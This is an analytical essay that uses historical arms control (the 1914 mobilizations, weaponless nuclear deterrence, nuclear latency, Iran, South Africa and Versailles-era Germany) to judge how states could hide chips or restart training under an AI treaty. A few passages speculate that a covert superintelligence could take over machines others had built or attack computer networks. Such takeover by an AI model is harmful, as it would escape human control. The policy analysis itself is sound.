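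Suppose two states have equally large data centres under inspection, and each could finish a forbidden training run in twelve days. If one starts openly, and the other notices within a day and takes two more to decide to follow, the second finishes three days behind. Three days mattered greatly to generals in 1914 because an army at the frontier could fight immediately. A new model would probably need weeks of testing and adaptation before it changed a military balance, so a three-day lead should be worth little unless the model could quickly disable the rival's data centres. If the first run were secret and the rival learned of it only at the end, the lead would be the full twelve days plus the time needed to decide. Secrecy, the first part of Van Evera's incentive, would therefore affect the size of the lead much more than a quick start would.

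Leaders' beliefs about how much they would lose by waiting while a rival rebuilt would matter as much as the true loss. The generals of 1914 misjudged the balance between attack and defence even though they could have learned from the American Civil War, the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War. No war has shown what a lead in frontier AI is worth, so leaders would have even less evidence to check their fears against. In the rebuilding game, a general who thought like Joffre would expect to lose a great deal by waiting, so a small suspicion that the rival had started rebuilding would be enough to make him start too.

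An outsider would struggle to tell a data centre built for commerce from one built for a forbidden model, because the chips, power supply and cooling are much the same. Training a very large model needs thousands of chips joined by fast links, while answering customers' questions can use smaller groups, but companies use the same large clusters for both. The clearest difference is in the computing jobs, which only inspectors or monitoring equipment with access to the machines could see. While inspection continued, the two sides could probably tell commerce from rebuilding more reliably than Germany and Russia could tell defence from attack in 1914.

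A crisis that ended the inspections would cause trouble. A government might expel foreign inspectors only because they knew where its most valuable targets were, but to its rival this would look like preparation for a restart. Moving copies of model weights to secure sites, calling engineers into government laboratories and spreading chips among more buildings would raise the same problem, because these steps would help a state both survive an attack and rebuild. Schelling saw the same difficulty with fallout shelters, which work best if people enter them before a war, when doing so might suggest that their government was about to start one.

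Commercial growth over several years resembles Russia's railway building more than its mobilization. A state could add data centres for medicine and business without breaking any rule, and each would shorten the time it needed to return to the frontier. A rival that saw its own position weakening might reason as Moltke did in May 1914 and prefer to break the agreement while it could still compete. Inspections might not relieve this fear, even if they confirmed that every new building was for civilian use.

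As far as the computing is concerned, a training run is far easier to stop than a railway mobilization, which could strand half a million men on the wrong lines if halted partway. Developers save copies of the partly trained weights at intervals to allow them to resume after a hardware failure, so a government could order a pause mid-run and lose very little work.

The surrounding measures would be harder to sustain. Schelling noticed that some kinds of readiness run down. Bombers that take off on warning come back short of fuel, with tired crews, and are less ready than before they left, so leaders feel pressure to use them while they can. A government that cleared its data centres for a rebuild would be taking computing power away from hospitals, banks and factories that relied on AI. It could not keep the chips idle for long, and once they were clear, starting the run would require little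 more sacrifice than waiting. It would have to choose between starting and standing down, perhaps before diplomats had finished talking.

A pause would also be hard to verify. The partly trained model is a file, and a rival could not be sure that every copy had been deleted. If one state had stopped halfway through a twelve-day run and the other a quarter of the way through, the first would still be three days ahead when both resumed, so the second would have some reason to refuse the halt. Assurances alone would not help much, because they can be false. On 30 July 1914 the French government advised Russia to announce that it was slowing its military preparations for the sake of peace, while continuing them.

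Governments could still make a halt easier by preparing for one. Russian planners had never drawn up a mobilization against Austria-Hungary alone, probably because they thought it unwise, and they may have exaggerated the difficulty of improvising one when ministers asked. Van Evera thinks German officers also overstated how hard it would be to turn the army east. The people who write a plan to rebuild AI would have similar power over leaders who did not understand the details. If the planners prepared only a full restart, a president who wanted a smaller response, such as assembling the staff but leaving the chips under inspection, would hear during the crisis that no such option existed.

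## Whether the ability to rebuild deters on its own

Some advocates of nuclear disarmament thought the preparations that worried Schelling would sustain a ban. If every major power could rebuild its weapons quickly, a government that broke the ban would soon face rivals with the same weapons, so it would have little reason to break it. On this view, states should openly and deliberately keep the ability to rebuild.

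### Disarmament that keeps the factories

The American writer Jonathan Schell made the best-known version of this case in his 1984 book *The Abolition*. Enforcing a ban on nuclear weapons had seemed to require a world government, and Schell saw no sign that anyone wanted one. Like Schelling, he thought the knowledge of how to make the weapons would outlast them, so he proposed a treaty that would let countries stay prepared to rebuild them but limit how far those preparations could go. He called this weaponless deterrence. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford 2010) quotes its central line: "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation".

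Schell compared leaders in such a world with chess players who call off a game four moves before checkmate instead of two. Aggression would still end in annihilation, but a few steps later, and he expected leaders to see that far ahead. In the meantime nobody could launch a missile by accident. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained that this left the world under nuclear deterrence, and Schell himself described his treaty as an extension of deterrence with its worst features reduced. Much later, in *The Power of Abolition*, he still held that if a country like Russia broke the ban, the others could do nothing to stop it except rearm.

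The idea also appealed to people who had no interest in abolition. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn thought a good mobilization base would make breaking an arms treaty unprofitable, and that a country with one could safely sign agreements it would otherwise have to refuse. After the Cold War, Mazarr (1995), in *Virtual nuclear arsenals*, took up a version in which states would take their weapons apart but keep the missiles, guidance sets, warheads and fissile material, so that they could rebuild a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. Two years later he still thought the concept was too undeveloped to make a final case for it.

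Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution wanted negotiators to settle in advance when a state may rearm. In *Thinking About Global Zero* (2010), he proposed that states destroy every nuclear warhead and keep no fissile material at the ready. The United States would keep dormant facilities and a plan for reassembling its experts so that it could build a modest number of warheads within months, and other states could do the same. A state could rearm if another broke the ban or, more controversially, developed an exceptionally lethal pathogen. A government that suspected a violation could take its intelligence to the UN Security Council before it had proof.

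Such rules would help governments tell a lawful response from a breakout. But O'Hanlon also wanted Washington to declare that in an extreme case it would rearm even if the Council rejected its evidence. One government could then rearm on its own suspicion, and in the rebuilding game a fairly small suspicion is enough to start a race.

### What a cheat could gain

Weaponless deterrence works if the victim can catch up before the cheat can make use of its lead. The size of the lead is

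lead = time to notice + time to decide + victim's rebuilding time − cheat's rebuilding time

Suppose two states each need 60 days to build their first weapons, and one starts in secret. The other notices on day 20 and takes five days to decide to respond, so it finishes on day 85, 25 days behind. If the cheat needs 40 days after its first weapon to make several more and destroy its rival's programme, it runs out of time and gains nothing. If the victim needs 90 days to rebuild instead of 60, the lead grows to 55 days, which is long enough for the cheat to succeed.

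Slower rebuilding does not shorten the lead. If both states needed 360 days and the victim still noticed on day 20, it would finish 25 days behind. If it noticed nothing until the cheat finished, it would be 365 days behind, compared with 65 days with faster rebuilding. A long breakout time therefore protects a treaty only when inspectors are likely to catch the cheat early. Without good inspection, it can make a secret start more valuable.

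Similar rebuilding speeds and timely detection keep the lead short, but the victim's rebuilding sites must also survive, or it will never catch up. Ford, a former American arms-control official, thinks these sites would be harder to protect than an arsenal. An enemy has to find and destroy a submarine at sea to remove its missiles, but it might be able to stop a state from rebuilding by destroying any one of the assembly plants, the stores of material, the missiles or the communications that connect them. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz answered that states could bury and scatter the facilities in deep tunnels. Ford doubted that this would protect a whole working system, since the parts would still have to come together.

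For deterrence to work, the victim must also be willing to match the cheat. In 1961 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, said that Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel did. Israel probably had its first bomb by 1967, and Egypt never built one. Ford reports a related worry that an American president might hesitate to restart production if doing so would prompt dozens of other countries to arm.

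### Objections from Glaser and others

Charles Glaser, a political scientist, argued in "The Flawed Case for Nuclear Disarmament" (1998) that disarmament would be safe only while the major powers were on very good terms, and that their existing weapons would pose little danger then anyway. If relations later worsened, the disarmed powers would face a race to rearm just when secure arsenals would have helped keep relations stable. Glaser had also warned in an earlier book that disarmament could make conventional war more likely.

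This is a strong argument against treating the ability to rebuild as a full replacement for weapons. It is weaker against disarmament as a whole, because accidents and unauthorized launches can happen even between governments on good terms. Rendall (2007), in *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation*, accepts that even a small yearly risk makes nuclear war nearly certain over centuries. He still prefers leaving Russia and the United States with about 200 warheads each, because states cannot reliably bind themselves not to rearm during a conflict, and a failed attempt to abolish nuclear weapons could make catastrophe more likely.

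The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz thought that only finished weapons could deter, because an aggressor could seize what it wanted and be ready to defend it before the victim had rebuilt any. In 1939, Germany and the Soviet Union took all of Poland in little more than a month. Ford adds that some states might want nuclear weapons because they fear a neighbour's conventional army. Such a state might accept a world in which everyone has rearmed, so a rival's threat to rearm too would not deter it.

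The 1991 Gulf War was close to a test of Waltz's point. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (Fuhrmann 2024) describes how Saddam Hussein began a crash programme after invading Kuwait in August 1990, aiming for one crude bomb by April 1991. American commanders worried that he might already have a device. They attacked anyway, and the ground war ended on 28 February, several weeks before his target date. Iraq had spent most of a decade building nuclear facilities, but it still could not build a bomb before the war ended.

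### What the statistics show

Historical data can test a narrower claim, that latent capability protects a country that has no bomb. Researchers call this capability nuclear latency and usually identify it by looking for plants that enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium. In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) counted 31 countries that became latent between 1939 and 2012, only 10 of which went on to acquire weapons. They also found preliminary evidence that latent countries were less likely to be the targets of militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another.

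In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, Mehta and Whitlark (2017) analysed several measures of latency against a range of military and bargaining outcomes and found the opposite, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". In *Reaping Rewards*, Fuhrmann (2024) used a design meant to separate cause from coincidence to examine how the onset of latency affected fatal disputes, international crises, foreign policy preferences and the stationing of American troops. In *Influence Without Arms*, which also draws on twenty case studies, he concludes overall that latency strengthens deterrence and influence but also triggers conflicts and arms races.

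These studies can disagree without any of them being wrong. Countries often build enrichment plants because they already have dangerous enemies, which makes latency look as if it causes conflict. Other latent countries are rich and have powerful allies, which makes latency look protective. The definition of latency also misses some capable states. Fuhrmann thinks a highly industrialized country with no enrichment plant might still build a bomb in less than a year if it made this its top priority, but it would count as having no latency in the data.

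Averages over so few countries are also fragile. In an invented example, every country faces a 3% yearly chance of attack without latency. Latency lowers this to 2% for 20 countries that nobody suspects of wanting a bomb and raises it to 9% for 5 that everybody suspects. The average for the 25 is 3.4%, so latency seems harmful. If a slightly different definition leaves out two of the suspected countries, the average falls to 2.9% and latency seems protective, though no country in the sample faces either average risk.

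Nuclear latency seems to help a country only under certain conditions. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, found that countries that use the threat of a bomb to win concessions from Washington do best with an intermediate capability. If they have too little, Washington doubts the threat, and if they have too much, it doubts their promise to stop. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, names three conditions for success: the means to make fissile material, high stakes, and an ability to reassure others that the country is not bent on arming. He thinks Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are in the best position. A country that fails to reassure others may become a target. A database he built with the political scientist Sarah Kreps lists 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking another country's nuclear plants.

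All this evidence comes from a world in which some states had nuclear weapons throughout, so it can show whether latency protects one unarmed country, but not whether a treaty would hold if every great power had only latency.

### Iran

In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said that a smart country would develop the capability to build a nuclear weapon without building one, and called this "the best deterrence." An article in War on the Rocks quotes him as an example of a view that many policymakers share. Iran has since been the hardest test of that view.

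In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted close inspection and limits on its enrichment plants and uranium stocks in return for sanctions relief. Negotiators chose the limits so that Iran would need at least a year, instead of two or three months, to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. (This excludes the time needed to turn the uranium into a working weapon.) The year was useful because inspectors would probably notice a dash for the bomb soon after it began, leaving other governments months to respond.

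The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about another year and then exceeded them step by step. In 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%, which takes little further work to raise to the 90% typical of weapons. By 2023 American officials estimated that Iran could produce enough material for one bomb in under two weeks. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of 60% uranium, enough for nine or ten bombs if enriched further. American intelligence had said publicly that March that Iran was not building a weapon.

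Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, bombing nuclear sites and killing scientists and military commanders. On 22 June the United States dropped its heaviest bunker-busting bombs on Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, and on the larger plant at Natanz. The war lasted twelve days. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again.

Iran's conventional forces probably did much to deter open attacks on its enrichment plants. The best argument that latency also deterred them is that nobody openly bombed the plants for almost two decades after they began work, despite many threats. But over the same period Iran had missiles, air defences and a powerful ally in Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. Israel badly weakened Hezbollah and damaged Iran's air defences in 2024, and the attack on the plants followed within a year. Iran's enemies also sabotaged its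 plants and assassinated its scientists throughout, so latency did not stop attacks they could deny.

Latency was also the main reason Israel gave for attacking. Its government said that Iran was close to a bomb. A few weeks earlier, NSI's *Influence Without Arms* (2025) summarized a talk in which Fuhrmann warned that states actively pursuing nuclear weapons risk preventive strikes on their facilities, while those with restrained programmes tend to benefit. Iran fits this well, since it faced no such attack while it kept to the deal and was struck when its breakout time was very short and its assurances had little credibility.

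However, the fit is not a strong test of the theory, because Fuhrmann's framework allows for both deterrence and instability when a latent state shows no restraint. In 2017, Mehta and Whitlark made a riskier prediction, that latency was more likely to harm Iran's economy and security than to help them. Events have since matched that prediction, though Mehta and Whitlark were writing when Iran was still in the deal.

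Iran's position differed from the one Schell described. Its main enemies already had nuclear weapons, so its ability to build one could not cancel an advantage they were about to gain. Iran could only threaten to become a new danger, which gave them good reason to act first. In a treaty among equals, each side's ability to rebuild would counter the other's. The Iranian case is more relevant to whether rebuilding sites would survive an attack. Drell and Jeanloz had relied on deep tunnels to protect such sites. Fordow was about as close to that design as any enrichment plant in the world, yet American bombers severely damaged it in a single night.

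### What an AI version would keep

A version of weaponless deterrence for AI could keep chips in sealed storage, engineers in permitted research jobs, and the most capable existing models in encrypted files that neither side could open without the other noticing. The MIRI draft would allow a much faster restart because it would leave monitored chips running.

Storing the chips would make an open restart easy to notice. A hundred thousand H100s fill about 12,500 servers, which weigh some 1,600 tonnes and need more than 100 megawatts of power to run. Suppose that moving and installing them takes 60 days and the forbidden training run takes 12. A rival alerted on the first day would finish only about three days behind, the same as if both sides' chips were already running. But if the inspectors had left and the rival learned of the run only when it ended, storage would lengthen its delay from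 14 days to 74. Easy detection would thus be a strength of the arrangement as long as neither side had chips outside storage. The two sides would also need similar stocks of chips to rebuild at similar speed, and the United States and China do not have similar stocks.

The stores would be vulnerable to attack because they would be few, above ground and known to the other side's inspectors. Scattering the chips among hundreds of small sites would protect them better but make them harder to monitor. Model weights are much easier to protect from bombs because a state can keep many copies, but each extra copy could be used in secret. Unlike Iran, both governments could answer an attack on their territory with nuclear weapons. An AI treaty between them would therefore rest partly on ordinary nuclear deterrence, which makes bombing a data centre much more dangerous than bombing Fordow. Nuclear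 deterrence would do less to discourage sabotage or a cyberattack.

Glaser's argument that a treaty is safe only when it is hardly needed is weaker for AI. Good relations between two governments make their warheads less dangerous but would not make a superintelligence controllable, so even friendly governments could benefit from a halt.

The threat to match a cheat is less convincing, though. A few nuclear weapons that can survive an attack give a state most of the protection it needs, even if its rival has many more, so finishing second can be good enough. A weaker AI system might not protect its owner as well. A government that had accepted the limits because it feared losing control of superintelligence would also be threatening to build what it feared. As Fuhrmann notes of nuclear threats, an opponent is more likely to dismiss a threat if carrying it out would hurt the state that made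 it. Such a government could more believably threaten to disable the rival's data centres, which it could do without having kept any ability to train a model.

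## Why hidden capability matters more as limits get deeper

Sealed stores would ensure that a side gained only a short lead by openly restarting only if neither side had chips elsewhere. Every deep limit depends on a similar condition, which inspection cannot fully guarantee. The same hidden stock gives a government a larger advantage as limits deepen, because its rivals have less to counter it with.

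### The arithmetic of fifty warheads

Suppose the United States and Russia each declare 1,500 nuclear warheads and one of them hides 50 more. The cheat has about 3% more warheads than its rival, which changes almost nothing. If both have cut to 100, the same 50 give the cheat 50% more. If both have declared zero, the cheat has 50 warheads and its rival has none.

Hidden warheads matter most when the rival's force could not survive an attack. If a rival keeps 100 warheads at 20 bases, five to a base, and each attacking warhead has an 80% chance of destroying its target, sending two to each base would use 40 of the attacker's 50 hidden warheads and leave the rival about 4 on average. The attacker would still have its declared 100. If the rival instead had 1,500 warheads at 300 such bases, an attack with all 50 hidden warheads would destroy about 200 and leave 1,300. A rival that kept half of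 its 100 warheads on submarines at sea would have at least 50 left whatever happened to its bases.

Strategists call this problem the instability of small numbers. Charles Glaser argued in 1998 that disarmament would be safe only between governments on very good terms. He returned to the problem in 2008 in "The Instability of Small Numbers Revisited", a paper on the prospects for disarmament and non-proliferation.

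In the early 1960s, Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who became President John F. Kennedy's science adviser, drew a curve to illustrate that the fewer weapons a treaty allows, the more inspection it needs. An invented example shows why. Suppose each government will tolerate a hidden stock of up to a tenth of the declared force, and a cheat hides one warhead at each of several sites. Inspectors have a full list of possible sites and search some of them at random. The last column shows how many they must search to have a 95% chance of finding at least one warhead.

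| Declared force on each side | Gain from 50 hidden warheads | Tolerable hidden stock | Share of sites to search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,500 | 3% | 150 | 2% |
| 100 | 50% | 10 | 26% |
| 10 | 500% | 1 | 95% |
| 0 | Monopoly | None | All |

If there are K hidden warheads and inspectors search a share s of the sites, the probability that they miss every warhead is about (1 − s)^K. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they need to search a share of about 1 − 0.05^(1/K). Real inspectors would not have a full list of sites and would do worse for any K.

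The same is true of records. Fetter (1996), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, urged the nuclear powers to start declaring their stocks while they still had tens of thousands of warheads, because an uncertainty that hardly matters with stocks that large could be decisive near zero. Carlson, in a policy brief for the Toda Peace Institute, expects that no state will make deep cuts unless it is confident that the others have not hidden a significant number of warheads.

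A later project on stability at low numbers, which held workshops from 2014 to 2016, considered the point at which cuts become destabilising. Reppy and Kelleher (2017), in *Stability at Low Nuclear Numbers*, reported that the United States and Russia could still destroy one another with 500 deployed warheads each. Below that, missile defences might stop whatever survived a first strike. They also came to doubt that a fixed balance was the right goal. Some early models of economic growth collapsed if any part grew out of step with the rest, and Reppy and Kelleher wanted a nuclear order that would instead correct itself after a shock. By that standard, a good treaty would need a way to handle the discovery of a dozen undeclared warheads without everyone rearming.

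Most nuclear states have always had small arsenals. Forsyth, writing for the US Air Force's Air University, calls such arsenals the global norm and counts about 1,000 warheads in all the nuclear states except the United States and Russia. But no treaty limits these forces and no inspector counts them, so their history is little guide to how a country would react if it learned that its treaty partner had secretly kept 50% more weapons than it declared.

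### How useful a few hidden weapons would be

Fetter and Oelrich (2010), in *Verifying a Prohibition on Nuclear Weapons*, think people overrate the monopoly in the bottom row of the table. A government must reveal a secret arsenal before it can threaten anyone with it, and everyone else can then respond with sanctions, conventional attack or new weapons of their own. The cheating government would have perhaps six months to two years before the others had rebuilt. In that time it would need dozens of warheads to strike the forces preparing to attack it and to stop its rivals from rebuilding, and dozens more to cover losses and failures. Fetter and Oelrich conclude that a violation becomes militarily significant somewhere between several dozen and a hundred deliverable weapons, so a handful of hidden warheads would matter little but 50 might be enough.

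Fetter and Oelrich also looked at about 50 crises between 1945 and 2005 in which only one side had nuclear weapons. The nuclear state got its way in about three-quarters of them, but in every case except the Berlin crisis of 1948, its much stronger conventional forces were enough to explain the result. They admit that this leaves out any crises that nuclear weapons prevented. Several of the non-nuclear states also had a nuclear-armed patron, which a cheat's victims would not have after complete disarmament.

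A hidden arsenal also gives a cheat a longer lead in the race to rebuild. When both sides start from nothing, the cheat's own rebuilding time reduces its lead. In the earlier example, two states that each needed 60 days finished 25 days apart. A cheat with finished weapons doesn't need to rebuild, so if its rival takes five days to decide and 60 to rebuild, the lead is 65 days.

A cheat's hidden weapons may be more useful for protection than for conquest. A 2008 commentary published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that Soviet leaders considered striking China's rudimentary arsenal in 1969 but held back, and that the United States chose not to attack North Korea's tiny and possibly defective stock. A cheat could rely on the same caution to deter the conventional attack meant to enforce the treaty, and build more weapons in the meantime. This would take fewer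 warheads than trying to dominate everyone else, so it is probably the more realistic danger.

### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa is the only country known to have built nuclear weapons and then given them up. It made six in the 1980s, each similar to the Hiroshima bomb, and began dismantling them in secret in July 1990. A year later it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme only in March 1993. He then gave the IAEA the programme's full history, a list of the people involved and permission to inspect any relevant site.

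According to Fetter, inspectors in South Africa easily confirmed that the declared bombs were gone and that the declared highly enriched uranium was in monitored storage. Proving that there was no more of this uranium was much harder. South Africa reported that its enrichment plant had produced considerably less than its design allowed, mainly because of accidents and because it had also made reactor fuel. The plant's handwritten operating records supported this. But when inspectors compared the uranium-235 entering the plant with the amount leaving as product or waste, the estimated input substantially exceeded the estimated output. The operators had kept poor records of how much was left in the waste.

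Measuring the 370 tons of waste, in some 600 cylinders, would have removed much of the doubt, but the IAEA decided it was not worth the expense. The agency concluded that the possible output was consistent with the declaration, within an accepted margin of 25 kilograms. It treats that amount as enough for one bomb, so the margin is large relative to a declared arsenal of six.

South Africa was also an easy case. Its government faced no nuclear-armed enemy, wanted other countries to believe it and had little reason to cheat, unlike the German army that hid weapons from Allied inspectors after 1919. Even so, the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, spoke of an "inherent difficulty" in proving an original inventory complete. Fetter puts the uncertainty in estimates of past plutonium production at around 5%, even with complete and accurate records. For a stock of 100 tonnes, roughly what the United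 States made during the Cold War, 5% is enough for 1,250 bombs at 4 kilograms each. Fetter thought a large nuclear power could hide a few dozen devices, and perhaps a few hundred. He did not expect inspections to make small-scale cheating impossible, and thought disarmament would become possible when governments no longer considered such cheating very likely or very important.

### How many AI chips would be missing

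An AI treaty has one advantage here because ordinary computers hardly matter. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports Plan A's estimate that a developer would have to link 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model, which no government could do secretly. The chips that matter are specialized, and *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives an estimate that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that states could declare.

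Plan A expects governments to find 98.5% of existing chips. A reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A* (2026) quotes a more detailed estimate from the same team, that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This 80% interval assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that the United States carries out its side competently.

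Recent figures suggest that counting the world's AI chips could be hard. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the AI hardware research group Epoch AI, estimated that chips smuggled past American export controls made up roughly a third of China's total compute at the end of 2025. That is about 3% of the world's compute, or twice the share that Plan A expects to go untracked. The two shares are not fully comparable, because China's government may well know where the smuggled chips are and could declare them under a treaty. The world total is also rough. An accounting error in Epoch AI's figures for a single company had inflated it by about 5% until Epoch AI corrected the error in April 2026.

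As long as the industry keeps growing, a fixed stock of hidden chips becomes a smaller share of the world's computing capacity, which helps inspectors. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months. If the world reaches the 200 million H100-equivalents that Plan A assumes for the start of 2029, the chips smuggled into China by 2025 would be about 0.3% of the total, even if all of them still worked.

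### How long a covert project would need

In one branch of Plan A, China keeps a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. That is 0.25% of the world's 200 million, or about 0.5% of the compute used for AI research, since roughly half of all chips are used for it. One reader calculated from this branch that the project would match the best human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in about 2044, more than ten years after the pause. The author who replied to him did not dispute the dates.

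The reader thought the covert project's progress was far too slow. The scenario's unrestrained race reaches superintelligence in 2031, so a pause that begins around 2030 leaves about a year of work. He asked why the covert project should need more than ten years to do that work, especially when it could read legitimate companies' published methods. He also thought the project seemed to start from weaker models than China would have accepted when it signed.

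The author answered that compute is a key driver of progress and that the covert project would have very little of it. Published methods would help the project, which is one reason Plan A relies on adding chips and slows software improvement.

The answer is reasonable but incomplete. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* cites Plan A's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that rule, a project with 200 times less research compute would need about 40 years to do what the larger project does in one. The branch assumes about 13 years, which allows for a good deal of help from published methods, though nobody knows whether the rule holds over such a wide range.

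The estimate is still uncertain. Astral Codex Ten reports that a project with the whole missing 1.5% would also need more than a decade, although it would have about six times as many chips as it does in the branch. By the same rule, six times the compute should make the work about three and a half times faster. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group admits that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

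The covert project would also have to avoid discovery the whole time. The author who replied to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog expected better monitoring, including reliable lie detectors, to rule out such a project by 2040, and thought inspectors would probably have found one of that size even without them. The scenario therefore gives the project less than a 10% chance of success and concludes that it isn't worth trying. The reader objected that China might sign the deal and cheat anyway, because the deal would slow the United States even if the cheating failed.

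A chance of success below 10% would not deter everyone. If every failure were exposed, a project with a 10% chance would still be worth trying for a government that considered winning more than nine times as good as getting caught was bad. Some leaders might see control of the first superintelligence that way, so the penalty for cheating would have to be severe as well as likely.

### The same chips after a shutdown

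Hidden chips lose value under Plan A because declared compute keeps growing. Forethought calculates that declared compute would rise about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. A hidden stock equal to 1.5% of the world's compute in 2030 would be about 0.015% of the world's compute in 2033. The covert project might still be dangerous, but legitimate developers would have far more capable systems to defend themselves with.

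Forethought prefers to stop adding chips and let capability rise slowly through better software. In that case the hidden share would not shrink, and the covert project could copy some of the new software. Forethought counts this as a serious drawback of its proposal.

If a shutdown destroyed chips, hidden chips would make up a larger share of the total. A hundred thousand hidden chips are 0.05% of 200 million. If governments had scrapped all but a million of the others, the hidden chips would be about 9% of what was left, and if governments had scrapped all the others, they would be the only ones left. One of Plan A's authors said a covert project of that size would worry him more after a shutdown. He imagined a 2040 in which people had learned to live without advanced computers and talks on restarting AI had stalled. By then the covert project might have cut the compute it needed by a factor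 of ten to a hundred, and be a few years from fully automating AI research.

The reader who had proposed dismantling the chip industry was not convinced. He thought that if Washington and Beijing were both frightened enough of AI to destroy their own chip factories, neither would want a covert project, and he put the chance that spies would find one at over 70%. He also understood that AI chips mostly fail after about five years of use. If so, the hidden stock would wear out before a ten-year project finished, a problem that a state hiding plutonium would not have. In a world without robots or large data centres, a hidden superintelligence would have to build an industry before it could use much force, and satellites would probably detect the construction. Under Plan A, it might instead take over the machines that everyone else had built.

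Another participant doubted the point about fear. However dangerous both governments think AI is, each could still gain power over the other by building something slightly more capable than the treaty allows. Fear would therefore lead them to set a lower limit, but it wouldn't remove the temptation to exceed it. The point about industry is stronger, though it applies less to a system that attacks computer networks, because such a system would need no factories.

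Hidden chips also differ from hidden warheads, which do not improve in storage, because they are useful before anyone reveals them. A covert project can train models for years in secret. Fetter and Oelrich's argument that a cheat must expose its arsenal to gain from it is therefore weaker for AI.

Wiesner's curve applies to chips as well. If the rest of the world used 100 million chips for AI research, inspectors could miss up to 500,000 and still hold a covert project to 0.5% of everyone else's research compute. If it used a million, they could miss only 5,000, and after a complete shutdown they would have to find every chip.

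## How Germany rearmed under the Versailles limits

Germany after the First World War is the best-documented case of a great power that rebuilt its forces while a treaty limited them. The German army hid weapons from inspectors, but the skills and designs it kept did more to help it rearm. The Allies knew about most of the important breaches early enough to act.

Only the loser disarmed, so the case is only a partial precedent for mutual limits. In 1929 Britain had more than 400,000 soldiers excluding those in India, France had over 350,000 in Europe, and Poland had over 250,000. Because Germany's rivals were still armed, its breakout should have been easier to stop than a race between disarmed rivals.

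### The limits and the inspectors

The Treaty of Versailles, in force from January 1920, capped the German army at 100,000 men, including at most 4,000 officers. It dissolved the Great General Staff, the officers who had planned Germany's wars, and banned tanks, poison gas, submarines and any military air force. The navy could keep six old battleships and thirty smaller warships. Germany also had to keep the Rhineland, along its western border, free of troops and fortifications. The Allies abolished German conscription and made soldiers enlist for twelve years so that Germany could not build up a large reserve by training many men briefly.

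The Inter-Allied Military Commission of Control checked the army's compliance, and separate commissions dealt with the navy and aviation. The army commission's officers could go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked. Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, counts 33,381 inspections by about 400 officers and 1,000 other staff. The commission paid informers up to 2.5% of the value of any hidden arms they helped it find. By May 1922, according to a newspaper tally that Tanner quotes, Germany had destroyed 5.9 million rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns and more than 13,000 aircraft.

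The inspectors started too late to know how many weapons Germany originally had. In the fourteen months between the armistice and the treaty's entry into force, the old army went home, hundreds of thousands of weapons passed to civilians, and the Germans destroyed others with nobody checking. Some of the missing weapons had been hidden. In February 1927 the army's commander, General Wilhelm Heye, told the German cabinet that the army illegally held about 350,000 rifles, 12,000 machine guns and 675 artillery pieces. It had three and a half illegal rifles for every soldier the treaty allowed, but Heye thought the ammunition would last for one day of battle.

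Inspection stopped for nearly two years after January 1923, when French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, over unpaid war reparations. The Germans refused to work with French or Belgian officers. According to Tanner, a general inspection between September 1924 and January 1925 found that Germany had met the terms in 95% of cases. The remaining breaches included a General Staff revived under another name, short-term recruits, and surplus weapons that Germany had not surrendered.

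The Allies withdrew the commission on 31 January 1927, although they had not settled every breach. The Locarno agreements of 1925 had improved relations, and the Allies, especially Britain, wanted inspections to end. Marshal Ferdinand Foch, the French chairman of the Allied committee overseeing the commission, announced that Germany had fully complied. Time's *Momentous Transition* commented that "Marshal Foch of all men best knows it is not true", but said Germany had disarmed enough to make France safe. The commission's final report went into the archives of the League of Nations. When a member of the British parliament asked in 1933 whether the government would publish it, the minister Anthony Eden replied that this was a matter for the League (Hansard, 1933).

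### What the army kept

General Hans von Seeckt, who led the army from 1920 to 1926, used the 100,000 men as a trained core around which a much larger force could form. He chose recruits carefully and prepared them for mobile warfare that would use weapons they were not allowed to own. Tractors stood in for tanks on exercises. By 1931 some units had dummy anti-tank guns with wooden barrels but real steel shields and sights. The British military attaché in Berlin calculated that if the army had secretly made and stored steel barrels, it could turn every dummy into a working gun within hours.

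When Hitler announced an army of 550,000 in 1935, the old force could supply one experienced soldier for every four or five new ones. The shortage of officers was much worse. At the old ratio of one officer for every 25 men, the new army needed 22,000 officers, and the treaty had allowed 4,000.

Tanner thinks historians have exaggerated the importance of the cadre, and that weapons design and testing mattered more. He argues that even if Germany had called up every illegally trained man, it would have had fewer soldiers than France had on active duty, and no heavy weapons. This is a good reason to doubt that the cadre made Germany dangerous in the 1920s, but it is less relevant to how fast the army could grow later, when the main shortage was of people who could train recruits.

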